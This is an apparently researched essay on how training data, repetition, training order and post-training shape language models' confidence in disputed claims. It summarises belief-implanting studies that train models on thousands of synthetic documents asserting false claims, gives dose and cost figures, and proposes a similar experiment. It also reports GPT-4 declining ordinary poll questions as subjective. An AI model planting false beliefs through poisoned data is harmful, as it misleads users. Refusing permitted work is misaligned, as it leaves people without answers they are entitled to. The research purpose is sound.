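The balance runs from −1, when every document that takes a side opposes the claim, to +1, when they all support it. A balance of 0 means an even split. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* uses the same measure for policies and finds that it correlates with the stances of the models trained on the text. The formula leaves out documents that take no side, so the tester should also report how many there are.

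The balance should cover everything in the corpus up to the model's cutoff, not just the latest text. In this invented example, a corpus gains documents in three periods, and each document supports one side.

| End of period | New documents | Share of new documents in support | Total documents | Share of total in support | Stance balance of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,000 | 10% | 8,000 | 10% | −0.80 |
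| 2021 | 6,000 | 40% | 14,000 | 22.9% | −0.54 |
| 2023 | 6,000 | 55% | 20,000 | 32.5% | −0.35 |

By the end of 2023, most new documents support the claim, but only 6,500 of the 20,000 documents in the corpus support it. Between the 2021 and 2023 cutoffs, the supporting share of the corpus rises by less than ten percentage points.

These figures count each document once, but developers repeat some text and omit other text. In the main training mix for OLMo 3, the scientific preprints appear about 2.4 times on average, while about a third of the available Wikipedia text is missing. The tester should count each document as many times as the model saw it. If the developer in the example had used the newest 6,000 documents twice, the final supporting share would be 37.7%. If two copies of each of the oldest 8,000 documents had remained, it would be 26.1%, and the gap between these two shares is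 larger than the whole change between 2021 and 2023.

The order of training may also matter. OLMo 2 learned first from a large general corpus and then from a smaller, more selective one. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that the year implied by its verbs moved forward by two years after the second stage. A small amount of text late in training might have more influence than its size suggests, which is a reason to report the stance balance separately for each stage.

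### When the corpus is secret

The developers of most commercial models don't release their training text, so the tester needs a public substitute. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides a collection of Common Crawl text from May 2013 to July 2024, divided into 114 parts. The tester could combine the parts dated up to the model's effective cutoff and measure the stance balance of the combined text. For models with cutoffs after July 2024, the tester would also need text from newer crawls.

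Some evidence suggests that a substitute corpus can work. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compares open corpora with little or no overlap and finds very similar stances on the eight policy issues. But all of these corpora contain a lot of web text, and stances on a narrow factual claim might vary more between corpora than stances on a broad political issue.

The substitute will also lack some of what the developer used. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl has stopped collecting *New York Times* articles and removed them from recent crawls over copyright concerns. A developer might have the newspaper's archive from another source. Anthropic's corpora also include private and synthetic data that no public crawl contains.

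The change in the supporting share between two cutoffs is probably easier to estimate than the share at either one. If the substitute contains too many skeptical websites in both periods, some of that error will cancel out. The tester can recalculate the change under different assumptions about duplicates, repeated text and missing newspapers, and report the range. If the share rises by 8 to 12 points under all of them, the comparison is still useful. If it rises under some and falls under others, the text-mix explanation gives no clear prediction for that claim, and the tester should set the claim aside before questioning any model.

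Open models remove most of this guesswork. With OLMo 3, a tester can search the actual training text, count the repetitions and compare the count with the estimate from a public substitute. A large difference would be a reason not to use the same substitute for a commercial model.

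## Comparing models trained on different text

Even when a tester knows what text two models were trained on, the models usually differ in other ways, and any of these differences could change their confidence in a claim. The table ranks the available comparisons from weakest to strongest. A comparison is stronger when less differs between the models besides the text about the claim.

| Comparison | What else changes |
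|---|---|
| Models from different companies | Almost everything |
| Successive models from one company | Often size, data filtering and post-training |
| One design, with training continued each year | The rest of that year's text and the total amount of training |
| One design, trained afresh for each year | The rest of the text and the random starting point |
| Copies of one model, each trained further on different documents | Little, if the documents match in number, length and style |

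The stronger comparisons mostly use small models or artificial text, so anyone studying ChatGPT or Claude still needs the weaker comparisons.

### Successive commercial models

Data filtering is the easiest change to overlook when a company replaces a model. If the company starts excluding low-quality websites, and most of the support for a claim came from those sites, the share of its training text that supports the claim falls even though nobody has changed their mind.

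*Same Text, Different Numbers* gives an idea of how much models can differ for reasons unrelated to their cutoffs. Models from seven companies rated the same 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions, on 13 measures such as how positive the answers sounded. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was only 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

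If differences in training text had caused the disagreement, models whose cutoffs were further apart should have agreed less. Across the 21 pairs of models, the correlation between the gap in cutoffs and agreement was 0.00. The OpenAI and Mistral models both had a cutoff of October 2023, and their rankings correlated at 0.62. Their average correlation with Google's model, whose cutoff was 15 months later, was also 0.62.

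This result does not count against the text-mix explanation. The models were given each transcript in the prompt and told to rely on nothing else, so the study tested how they read a text, not what they had learned in training. It is better evidence about background variation, since about a third of the variation in scores came from some models consistently giving higher or lower scores than others. If one company's model rates a laboratory origin ten points higher than another's, the two may only be using the scale differently.

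A newer model can also answer differently because it is more capable, even when given the same text. The study repeated part of the test on 250 calls with newer OpenAI and Google models. One measure required the models to count specific details, such as names and dates, and divide by the number of words. The correlation between the two companies' models on this measure rose from 0.37 to 0.61, largely because the newer models counted better. The correlation on how positive the answers sounded barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.92.

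The study also compared individual models with themselves, which avoids differences in post-training. DeepSeek's and Qwen's cutoffs fell in the middle of 2024, the year of the calls, so the study could compare each model's scores on calls from before and after its cutoff. It used the other five models to adjust for changes in scores over the year that had other causes. With this adjustment, DeepSeek's scores moved further from the other models' average after its cutoff, by about 4% of the usual distance, and Qwen's did not change. A tester could likewise compare one model's confidence in claims that changed before its cutoff with its confidence in claims that changed afterward. Because the two groups would contain different claims, this design needs well-matched controls.

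When comparing successive releases, it helps to include two models from the same company with the same training cutoff. Any difference between these two must come from something other than newer text, so its size gives the tester a rough idea of how large a difference to ignore when the cutoffs differ.

### Models trained up to each year

Some researchers have trained series of models that share a design but differ in how recent their training text is. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two such series built for finance. Predicting a share price isn't a fair test for a model that has already learned what happened to it. ChronoBERT fills in missing words, and ChronoGPT continues a text. Each series has 26 versions, one for every year from 1999 to 2024.

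He and colleagues trained the 1999 versions on 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, including web pages, news articles and scientific papers. They then continued the training year by year, using 65 billion tokens of later text in total, so each later version builds on what the previous one learned.

Repeating old text during training makes the text mix harder to calculate. The 1999 version of ChronoBERT went through its small corpus more than 70 times, for a total of 460 billion tokens. If later training used each new token once, text from before 2000 would make up about 88% of the 2024 version's training tokens. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT went through the corpus only about three times, so the same calculation gives 24%. Two models with the same cutoff and the same documents could therefore have very different text mixes. He and colleagues also added pages from Common Crawl starting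 with the 2013 version, so a difference between the 2012 and 2013 versions might reflect the new source rather than a change in opinion.

Later that year the same team released chat versions, described in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025). To keep later knowledge out of post-training, they had GPT-4.1 screen the example conversations and kept only the roughly 425,000 that someone could have written before 2000. Every version appears to use the same examples, which holds post-training constant, and those examples can't contain a rule about how to discuss COVID-19.

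To check for leakage of later text, the team gave each chat version a list of three consecutive US presidents and had it complete the name of the next one. For elections after a version's cutoff, none of the 73 completions was correct, compared with 67 of 83 for earlier elections. This result is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. Every version from 2015 onward named George W. Bush where the answer was Barack Obama, who had been president since 2009. A model that makes such mistakes could also fail to name a later president whose election was in its training text. A tester should therefore estimate each version's effective cutoff as well.

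The chat versions are weak by current standards. An automatic judge preferred the 1999 version's answers to those of a similarly sized Qwen chat model only 12.6% of the time, and the 2024 version's 16.8% of the time. The Qwen model was trained on about 31 times as much text.

Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, instead trained 13 models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. They trained these 149-million-parameter models on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages. Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because a tokenizer built on later text could contain tokens for words that were not yet common in that model's year.

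Gebhart and Funk guard against leakage mainly by dating papers to their publication year, patents to their application year and web pages to the year they were collected. A wrong publication year in the database could still let later text in. The same web page can also appear in several years' collections, so pages that stay online longer count more in the later models.

Models trained from scratch start from different random numbers, so some of the difference between two models is due to chance. A researcher can measure this chance variation by training several models for the same year. With continued training, the effect of newer text is harder to separate from the effect of more training, and the newest text always comes last. Training from scratch therefore ranks higher in the table.

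Talkie 1930, a much larger model with 13 billion parameters, learned only from historical text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. On questions of knowledge and inference, it gave the highest probability to a correct answer 44.0% of the time. Talkie web, a model of the same size trained on web text, did so 34.1% of the time. But when models had to write their own answers, those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones.

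Some of these questions concern real disputes. One is about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The expected answer comes from an Indian nationalist historian, and one of the wrong answers comes from a colonial commission. But the question specifies whose view to give, so it tests whether a model can represent a viewpoint, not how confident the model is that the viewpoint is right.

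No published study appears to have asked any of these yearly or historical models how likely a disputed claim is to be true. A tester could start with the 2021 and 2023 versions of ChronoGPT, since those years are the most useful pair for the laboratory-origin claim. They may have learned too little about the dispute to answer, so the tester should first ask them basic questions about it. SciTBERT covers the same years, but its corpus has more research papers and no separate news collection, so it is less suited to measuring the effect of public argument.

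A tester could check the method on a joint change by comparing Talkie 1930 and Talkie web on continental drift, which most geologists rejected in 1930 and accept today.

### Media-diet models

Models from different years are trained on text that differs on many subjects, not only on the claim being studied. Researchers can avoid this by training copies of one model further on different documents. In an early example, Chu, Andreas and colleagues adapted BERT, a small model that fills in missing words, to a week of COVID-19 coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio (*Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, 2023).

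They then compared the models with answers that each outlet's audience had given in Pew surveys between March and June 2020. A survey question became a sentence with a gap, such as one saying that closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". For each answer, the score was the adapted model's probability relative to that of the original BERT:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{adapted}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{original}}(\text{answer})}$$

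BERT originally gave "necessary" a probability of 18.8%. If the adapted version had given it 28.2% (an invented figure), the score would have been 1.5. A score above 1 means the week of news made the answer more probable.

The correlation between the scores and the share of people choosing each answer was 0.458 across 32 questions, two answers per question and four audiences, compared with 0.274 for the original BERT's probabilities. A week's coverage averaged only 384 articles, but the training went through them 20 times. The result suggests that a small amount of text can bring a model's token probabilities closer to public opinion if the training repeats it often enough.

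The scoring method mattered a lot. Chu and colleagues added the probabilities of synonyms, so that "required" counted toward "necessary". Without this step the correlation was 0.190, lower than the original BERT's correlation when synonyms were counted. The correlation also pools all the questions, so it could be positive even if the models for the four outlets barely differed. Chu and colleagues don't list the 32 questions, so readers can't tell whether any concerned the origin of the virus. Because people choose their news, a match between an outlet's model and its audience does not show that the coverage caused the audience's opinions.

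### Implanted facts and credible sources

A more direct experiment trains a model on documents that all assert something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not*. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, the researchers had another model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

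The trained models often used the false claims in related tasks. For example, a model trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F could apply that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Most of the claims also persisted when a second model argued against them, although those that contradicted basic knowledge persisted less reliably.

Slocum and colleagues then varied how credible the documents looked. They replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones in one set and believable fictional ones in another, and removed all names and affiliations in a third. These changes did not affect how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Adoption depended more on whether the documents stated the claim directly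 and agreed with each other.

This is some of the best evidence on whether a model gives official sources more weight, and it suggests that the CDC's name on a page may have little effect beyond that of the text itself. But all the documents in each set took the same side, so training never set a credible source against a doubtful one. Slocum and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn to trust sources that look reliable. Credibility may matter only when sources disagree, as they usually do in a public dispute.

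The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much text a change requires. The false claims typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Claims that were less plausible to the original model required more documents. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked, so a tester should compare claims that start with similar probabilities.

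With the total amount of training held constant, repeating fewer documents many times instilled belief about as well as using 40,000 different ones, at least for the more plausible claims. For one implausible claim, belief was 80% with the 40,000 different documents but 50% with 2,000 repeated ones. Hundreds of copies of one news story left in a corpus could therefore have nearly as much effect as hundreds of separate stories.

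### Contradictory training data

Real corpora contain both sides of a dispute, and so did the correctly and incorrectly solved mathematics problems on which Krestnikov trained his models. He measured the correct solution's share of the probability like this:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum includes every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced for the problem. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, a model that copied frequencies would score 50%.

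The probabilities of the wrong solutions need to be added together, because comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, as Krestnikov originally did, can mislead. When he increased the number of competing false rules from one to two, the correct solution's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. But it won 79% of the individual comparisons, up from 47%, because the two false rules split the remaining probability between them. When he revised the paper, he withdrew his claim that this increase showed a growing preference for truth.

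The same mistake is easy to make with a disputed claim. A model might split the probability it gives to a natural origin of COVID-19 among "bat", "market" and "wildlife". A tester who compared "laboratory" with "bat" alone could wrongly conclude that the model gave a laboratory origin a higher probability than a natural one.

Krestnikov also gave each problem one correct solution and one, two or four random errors, then measured the correct solution's share in models with 86 million parameters.

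| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct share of the text | Correct share of the model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

The model's probability changed about two-thirds as much as the correct share of the text did. A 30-point fall in that share lowered the probability by about 20 points.

Errors that did not follow a single consistent false rule could also remove the correct solution's advantage. In one set of experiments, the false answer depended on a digit in the problem, so a model could learn to predict it. In models with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. It remained below 50% in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. Krestnikov notes that lower confidence in the arithmetic, rather than a shift toward the false answers, could explain these figures.

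These experiments separate the effect of the training text from the effect of the truth better than any comparison of commercial models can. Mathematics is a special case, though, because a model can learn from the other problems the rules that lead to a correct solution, whereas it cannot derive the origin of one virus from the origins of others in this way.

### The order of training

Comparing models by text mix or number of copies leaves out when a model learned from each document. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether models retain any trace of this timing. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with random strings so that the model could not draw on its earlier training, and trained Llama-3.2-1B on the facts in six stages.

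They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to identify which stage a name came from. It distinguished the first stage from the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for names not used to train it. Retraining the model on an earlier stage made that stage look like the most recent one. After 30 more passes through all the facts in mixed order, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

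After some extra training, a model could also report which of two training stages a name came from, with about 80% accuracy. This shows that models can use the information, but not that they do so when answering ordinary questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not train a model on contradictory statements in different stages, so the study can't show whether a model would favor the later statement.

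If text learned last did outweigh earlier text, it would affect comparisons across cutoffs, since ChronoGPT and perhaps some commercial models learn the newest text last. A tester might then mistake an effect of training order for an effect of evidence, because either could change a model's confidence before the balance of the accumulated text changes.

### Reading a document and learning from it

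Putting documents in a prompt takes much less compute than training on them, but it affects a model differently, so it may not show which sources a model treats as reliable after training. Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant their false claims through persuasive instructions in the prompt. The models used the claims in related tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged or told to reason from first principles. Models trained on the documents mostly continued to assert the claims.

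Source credibility also seems to affect models differently in prompts than in training. When documents in a prompt conflict, models favor the more credible source, although repeating the less credible claim can reverse the preference. In the training experiment, changing the names of people and institutions had no such effect.

A possible reason is that, in a prompt, the source appears next to the claim when the model answers. In training, each document changes the model's parameters slightly, and the model is trained to predict the document's words regardless of who wrote them. A model could learn from CDC pages what the CDC tends to write without becoming much more confident that it is true. This explanation is untested. For now, a tester should not assume that a model that gives extra weight to a health agency's page in a prompt also did so in training.

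### A feasible experiment

None of these experiments varies the share of supporting documents separately from the credibility of their sources. A small research group could run an experiment that does, with an open base model such as OLMo 3.

The researchers would invent 15 plausible disputes, such as whether a fictional dam failed because of poor concrete or an earthquake. The corpus would contain no existing text about these disputes, so the researchers would control the full mix of supporting and opposing documents. For each dispute, the model would learn from 10,000 documents, the upper end of the range in which the claims in *Believe It or Not* began to take hold. The share of documents supporting the claim would be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. At each share, the credible sources would support the claim, oppose it or be evenly divided, giving 15 combinations.

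The group could train 15 copies of the base model, rather than the 225 models needed to train one for each dispute and combination. Each copy would train on all 15 disputes, with a different combination for each dispute. The combinations would rotate from one copy to the next, so that each dispute is paired with all 15 across the copies. Every copy would also train on an equal number of ordinary web pages, in random order. The researchers would then measure each copy's confidence in each claim, using several wordings.

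| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Confidence rises with the supporting share, whoever the sources are | The model follows the text mix |
| At the same share, confidence is higher when credible sources support the claim | The model gives weight to sources |
| Credibility matters only near an even split | Sources act as a tiebreaker |
| Confidence hardly changes | The training was too weak, or the measure is not sensitive enough |

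Generating the text would cost only about $540. Each dispute needs up to 9,000 documents on each side, or 270,000 across all disputes, and Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 documents. A program could then swap the names of the sources without changing anything else.

The experiment could also test whether later text counts for more by putting the supporting documents last in some copies instead of in random order. In other copies, the supporting documents could report measurements, such as strength tests on the dam's concrete, while the opposing ones only state their conclusion. If adding measurements raised the model's confidence while the share of supporting documents stayed the same, the model would be responding to something closer to evidence than that share.

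The main weakness is that half of the training text would concern the 15 disputes, whereas in a real corpus the documents on any one claim are scattered among billions of others. The group could test whether the effect survives by repeating a few of the combinations with the documents spread through a much longer training run. They could also add a real claim, such as a laboratory origin for COVID-19, though the text about it already in the corpus would dilute the effect.

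## Separating the effect of post-training

Training copies of one base model on different documents can show how text affects confidence, but most people use assistants, which also go through post-training. A developer can change how an assistant answers a disputed question without adding any text about the dispute to its corpus. To help isolate this effect, a tester can compare one model at different stages of post-training, which keeps the original corpus the same, or compare two versions of an assistant with the same data cutoff.

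### How post-training sets a way of answering

Post-training usually starts with people or other models writing good replies to thousands of requests. The training program then adjusts the model to predict those replies token by token, as it earlier did with web pages. Suppose 500 of the examples concern abortion, gun control and immigration, and every reply sets out two views without choosing between them. The model may answer a question about the origin of COVID-19 in the same way, even though none of those examples mentions a virus, because it has learned a pattern for questions that resemble the ones in the examples.

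Ratings come next. A person or another model reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. In direct preference optimization, a method that OLMo 3's developers used, the training program then tries to increase this quantity:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{preferred})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{preferred})} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{rejected})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{rejected})}$$

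Here *p*<sub>old</sub> is the probability the model gave to a reply before this stage, and *p*<sub>new</sub> is the probability it gives now. If raters preferred "Scientists disagree about the origin" to "A laboratory accident is more likely, at about 60%", training would raise the probability of the first reply relative to the second. The raters may have chosen it because it was more accurate or because it sounded more careful, but the program receives only their choice.

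Developers can also turn written rules into rewards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for replies that better match a list of traits. One trait is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree, and another is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Anthropic has trained models on traits like these since early 2024. A company can reuse the same traits, examples and ratings for each new assistant.

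This training can affect a model's answers on subjects it wasn't meant to cover. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* reports that teaching Claude even a narrow behavior often has broad effects. Anthropic worries, for example, that a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations could teach the model to put protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to. Similarly, training a model not to take sides on abortion could make it reluctant to say that vaccines don't cause autism.

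### What the published rules imply

Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how its general-access Claude models should behave. In it, the company asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. If training achieved this, the CDC's rewording of its page on vaccines and autism would hardly affect Claude's confidence in a link, because the evidence hardly changed. A convincing new trial would change it even if health agencies were slow to react.

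Post-training could therefore either hold an assistant's confidence constant or make it follow the evidence. A tester who found that Claude's confidence followed the evidence would not know whether the model had learned to do so from its corpus or from this rule. Testing the base model would help, but Anthropic does not release its base models.

Anthropic's even-handedness policy could have a different effect. The company wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should therefore describe both sides on the laboratory-origin claim, but not on whether vaccines cause autism, where the major scientific reviews agree. But the model has to distinguish these cases, and a political fight produces a lot of text that makes a settled question look open. Its confidence might then stay steady for years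 and jump toward 50% once it starts treating the claim as political.

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that users can override only with an explicit instruction. Context can override weaker defaults. For example, OpenAI (2025) treats a request to talk like a realistic pirate as permission to swear.

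OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and kept objectivity as the default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revised rules also call for openness about what a model does and does not know.

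A model that followed these rules would give the same probability of a laboratory leak to someone who believes in one as to someone who doubts it. The rules are less clear about what a model should do when a claim's standing changes. OpenAI's default of objectivity does not by itself settle how much weight a model should give to an agency's new position, so it is harder to derive a prediction for the CDC's page from that default than from Anthropic's constitution.

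A change in the rules a model follows can also look like a change in what it believes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Suppose a tester asks, "Why did the CDC admit that vaccines cause autism?" An older model might go along with the premise and a newer one might correct it, even if both give the claim the same probability. Testers can avoid this problem by asking neutral questions.

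The October revision may matter less than its new structure suggests. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, judges it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. But CNA also reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models internalize the principles. These methods could change the models' answers even where the rules stayed the same.

### Why a rule is not proof of behavior

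Both companies acknowledge that their models do not fully follow the published rules. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. Training can lag behind an update, teach the wrong behavior by accident, fail to cover unusual situations, or produce the right answers for reasons that do not carry over to new situations. A tester therefore can't use a rule's publication date as the date when a model's behavior changed.

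Anthropic tested its even-handedness policy in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair containing requests for help written from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. A model scored well on even-handedness if it gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. A separate measure recorded how often it acknowledged opposing views.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
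|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. The two Claude models came from the same company and ran with the same system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation starts), but one acknowledged opposing views much more often than the other. Similar rules can evidently produce different amounts of hedging.

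The comparison between companies has several weaknesses. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts and the other models with theirs, and it has found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. Most of the topics came from US politics. A Claude model did the grading, although grading with GPT-5 gave broadly similar results.

More importantly for this test, the scores measure whether a model treats two sides alike, not whether its confidence fits the evidence. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against a link between vaccines and autism could get a perfect score. The scores also don't cover base models, so they can't show how much of the even-handedness came from post-training.

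Anthropic regularly updates the system prompt on its website, so a Claude model's answers there can change without any retraining. A tester should use the developer interface instead, with either no system prompt or the same one for every model.

### Keeping the corpus fixed

OLMo 3 is well suited to the first comparison because its developers released the base model, the version trained on example answers, the version trained on preferences and the final assistant, along with most of the training data. All four versions start from the same pre-training corpus. If the base model gave a laboratory origin a probability of 30% and the version trained on example answers gave it 45%, post-training would have caused the change. The tester could then search the example answers for the claim. If it never appeared there, the model must have learned a more general habit.

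*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* comes closest to this comparison, but covers only political stances. The researchers sampled the training datasets of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, counted the left- and right-leaning documents in each sample, and measured the balance of stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection.

To measure the models' own stances, they used 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. They put each statement to a model in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each version, for 2,160 answers per statement. The last column of the table gives the correlation across the eight issues between each dataset's stances and those of the model trained on it.

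| Dataset | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main corpus | 473,837 | 18,196 | 10,260 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, second stage of pre-training | 188,107 | 5,758 | 3,472 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3, example answers | 144,927 | 3,289 | 523 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3, preference data | 223,736 | 4,205 | 941 | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training corpus | 194,335 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 0.88 |
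| Pythia, pre-training corpus | 174,849 | 7,807 | 3,060 | 0.66 |

The average correlation was 0.88 over seven pairs of models and datasets. Five of these pairs use OLMo 3, because the researchers compared the preference data with both the preference-trained version and the final assistant. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

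The correlation stayed high through post-training. The researchers compared each later version of OLMo 3 with the data from its own stage. Those data leaned in the same direction as the main corpus on all eight issues, and the example answers leaned significantly more strongly on five. The high correlation therefore doesn't show whether OLMo 3 kept the stances it had learned from the corpus or learned the same stances again in post-training.

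A correlation also can't show how much a model's answers change. If post-training pulled a model's confidence in every claim halfway toward 50%, the correlation with the training text would stay the same, even though the differences between claims would halve.

Eight issues are too few for a precise estimate. Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. The three models' corpora are also so alike that the study can't distinguish the effect of one from that of another. The stances in Falcon 2's corpus correlate at 0.956 with those in OLMo 3's main corpus. From these two figures, we can calculate the lowest possible correlation between Falcon 2 and OLMo 3's corpus:

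$$0.88 \times 0.956 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.88^2)(1 - 0.956^2)} \approx 0.70$$

Falcon 2 must therefore agree fairly closely with a corpus it was not trained on. Its own corpus may still have caused its stances, but so could anything else that affects all of these models and corpora. For example, if one side of an issue had better arguments, people might write more in its favor, and a model that could weigh arguments might favor it too. The researchers accept that their correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model. The experiment with invented disputes could show this.

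Commercial assistants may not keep their base models' stances to the same extent. For example, Anthropic trains Claude not to reveal a political leaning, which could weaken the connection between its pretraining corpus and its answers.

### Topics that post-training promotes or suppresses

Post-training can also affect which ideas a model brings up. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared base and post-trained models from eight open families, including OLMo 3. They asked each model for the best or most promising solution to climate change in 64 wordings, collected 50 replies to each wording, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

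Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy much more often than base models did, and political change and alternative economic systems less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were 44.7 times as high for large post-trained models as for the smaller base models. If a base model mentioned it in 20% of replies, its odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 44.7 gives about 11 to 1, or 92% of replies, which is about 4.6 times as often. This comparison combines the effects of post-training and size, but post-training also raised the odds in models of similar size.

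Post-training made the open models less likely to mention nuclear power, but the commercial models in the study, which included Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, mentioned it much more often. Peter and colleagues had no base versions of the commercial models, so they could not tell whether post-training was responsible. A tester therefore should not estimate the effect of post-training on an open model and subtract it from Claude's or ChatGPT's answers.

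On poverty and homelessness, post-trained models were more likely to suggest a universal basic income and less likely to suggest reforms to pensions or to the way landlords operate. The range of ideas narrowed on both subjects.

How often a model mentions an idea does not measure how confident it is in that idea. A model could consider nuclear power effective and still leave it out of a one-sentence reply. The result is still a reason to avoid open questions such as "How did the pandemic start?" If a newer assistant stopped mentioning a laboratory leak, post-training might only have taught it to give shorter, more conventional answers. Asking for the probability of each explanation would avoid this ambiguity.

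### Keeping the cutoff fixed

The second comparison uses two versions of an assistant with the same data cutoff. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. The March version answered 97.6% of them and the June version 22.1%. When asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the March version picked an answer, while the June version called the question subjective and replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

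OpenAI listed September 2021 as the cutoff for both versions. Chen and colleagues describe OpenAI's updates as opaque, and outsiders can't rule out that the company added some newer text. But three months of news would hardly make a model stop answering poll questions, so a change in post-training is a much better explanation.

They suggest that the June version had become worse at following instructions, including the instruction to pick the single best option. That may be part of the reason, but the reply about personal opinions looks more like a learned refusal. The June version also answered 5% of the sensitive questions it was supposed to decline, down from 21%.

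Counting refusals alone would not have revealed the change in GPT-3.5. It answered almost every poll question in both March and June, but 27% of its answers were different in June. Repeating the test on the same version changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the difference came from the update.

Between the two versions, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers on a US medical licensing exam also changed, and its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. An update can therefore change answers to factual questions as well as opinion questions, though the change is usually smaller than the change in GPT-4's response rate to the polls.

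Refusals can bias a comparison even when the tester counts them. GPT-4 answered about 1,470 of the poll questions in March and about 333 in June. The questions it still answered were probably the ones it treated as least controversial. If a tester averaged confidence over all the questions each version answered, the two averages would cover different questions. It is better to compare confidence only on questions that both versions answered and to report refusals separately.

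Some of the controls should be claims that people disputed throughout the period, with no major change in the evidence or the balance of text. Suppose two versions with the same cutoff differ by one point on undisputed claims and by six points on disputed ones. Post-training has probably changed how the assistant handles disputes. A tester who used only undisputed controls to compare models with different cutoffs would correct for one point and attribute the other five to new text.

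### Assistant-written text in later corpora

Recent base models are not completely free of the effects of post-training, so using them only partly avoids the problem. People publish chatbots' answers on websites, and developers collect those pages for the next training corpus. Some developers, including Anthropic, add synthetic data directly. A new base model can therefore learn to predict the guarded answers that an earlier assistant, possibly another company's, learned to give from ratings and rules.

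Developers sometimes deliberately add question-and-answer text to pre-training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* lists FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers, in the pre-training data of OLMo 2, Marin and SmolLM3. FLAN does not consist of chatbot replies, but these base models had already been trained on examples of answered requests before post-training began.

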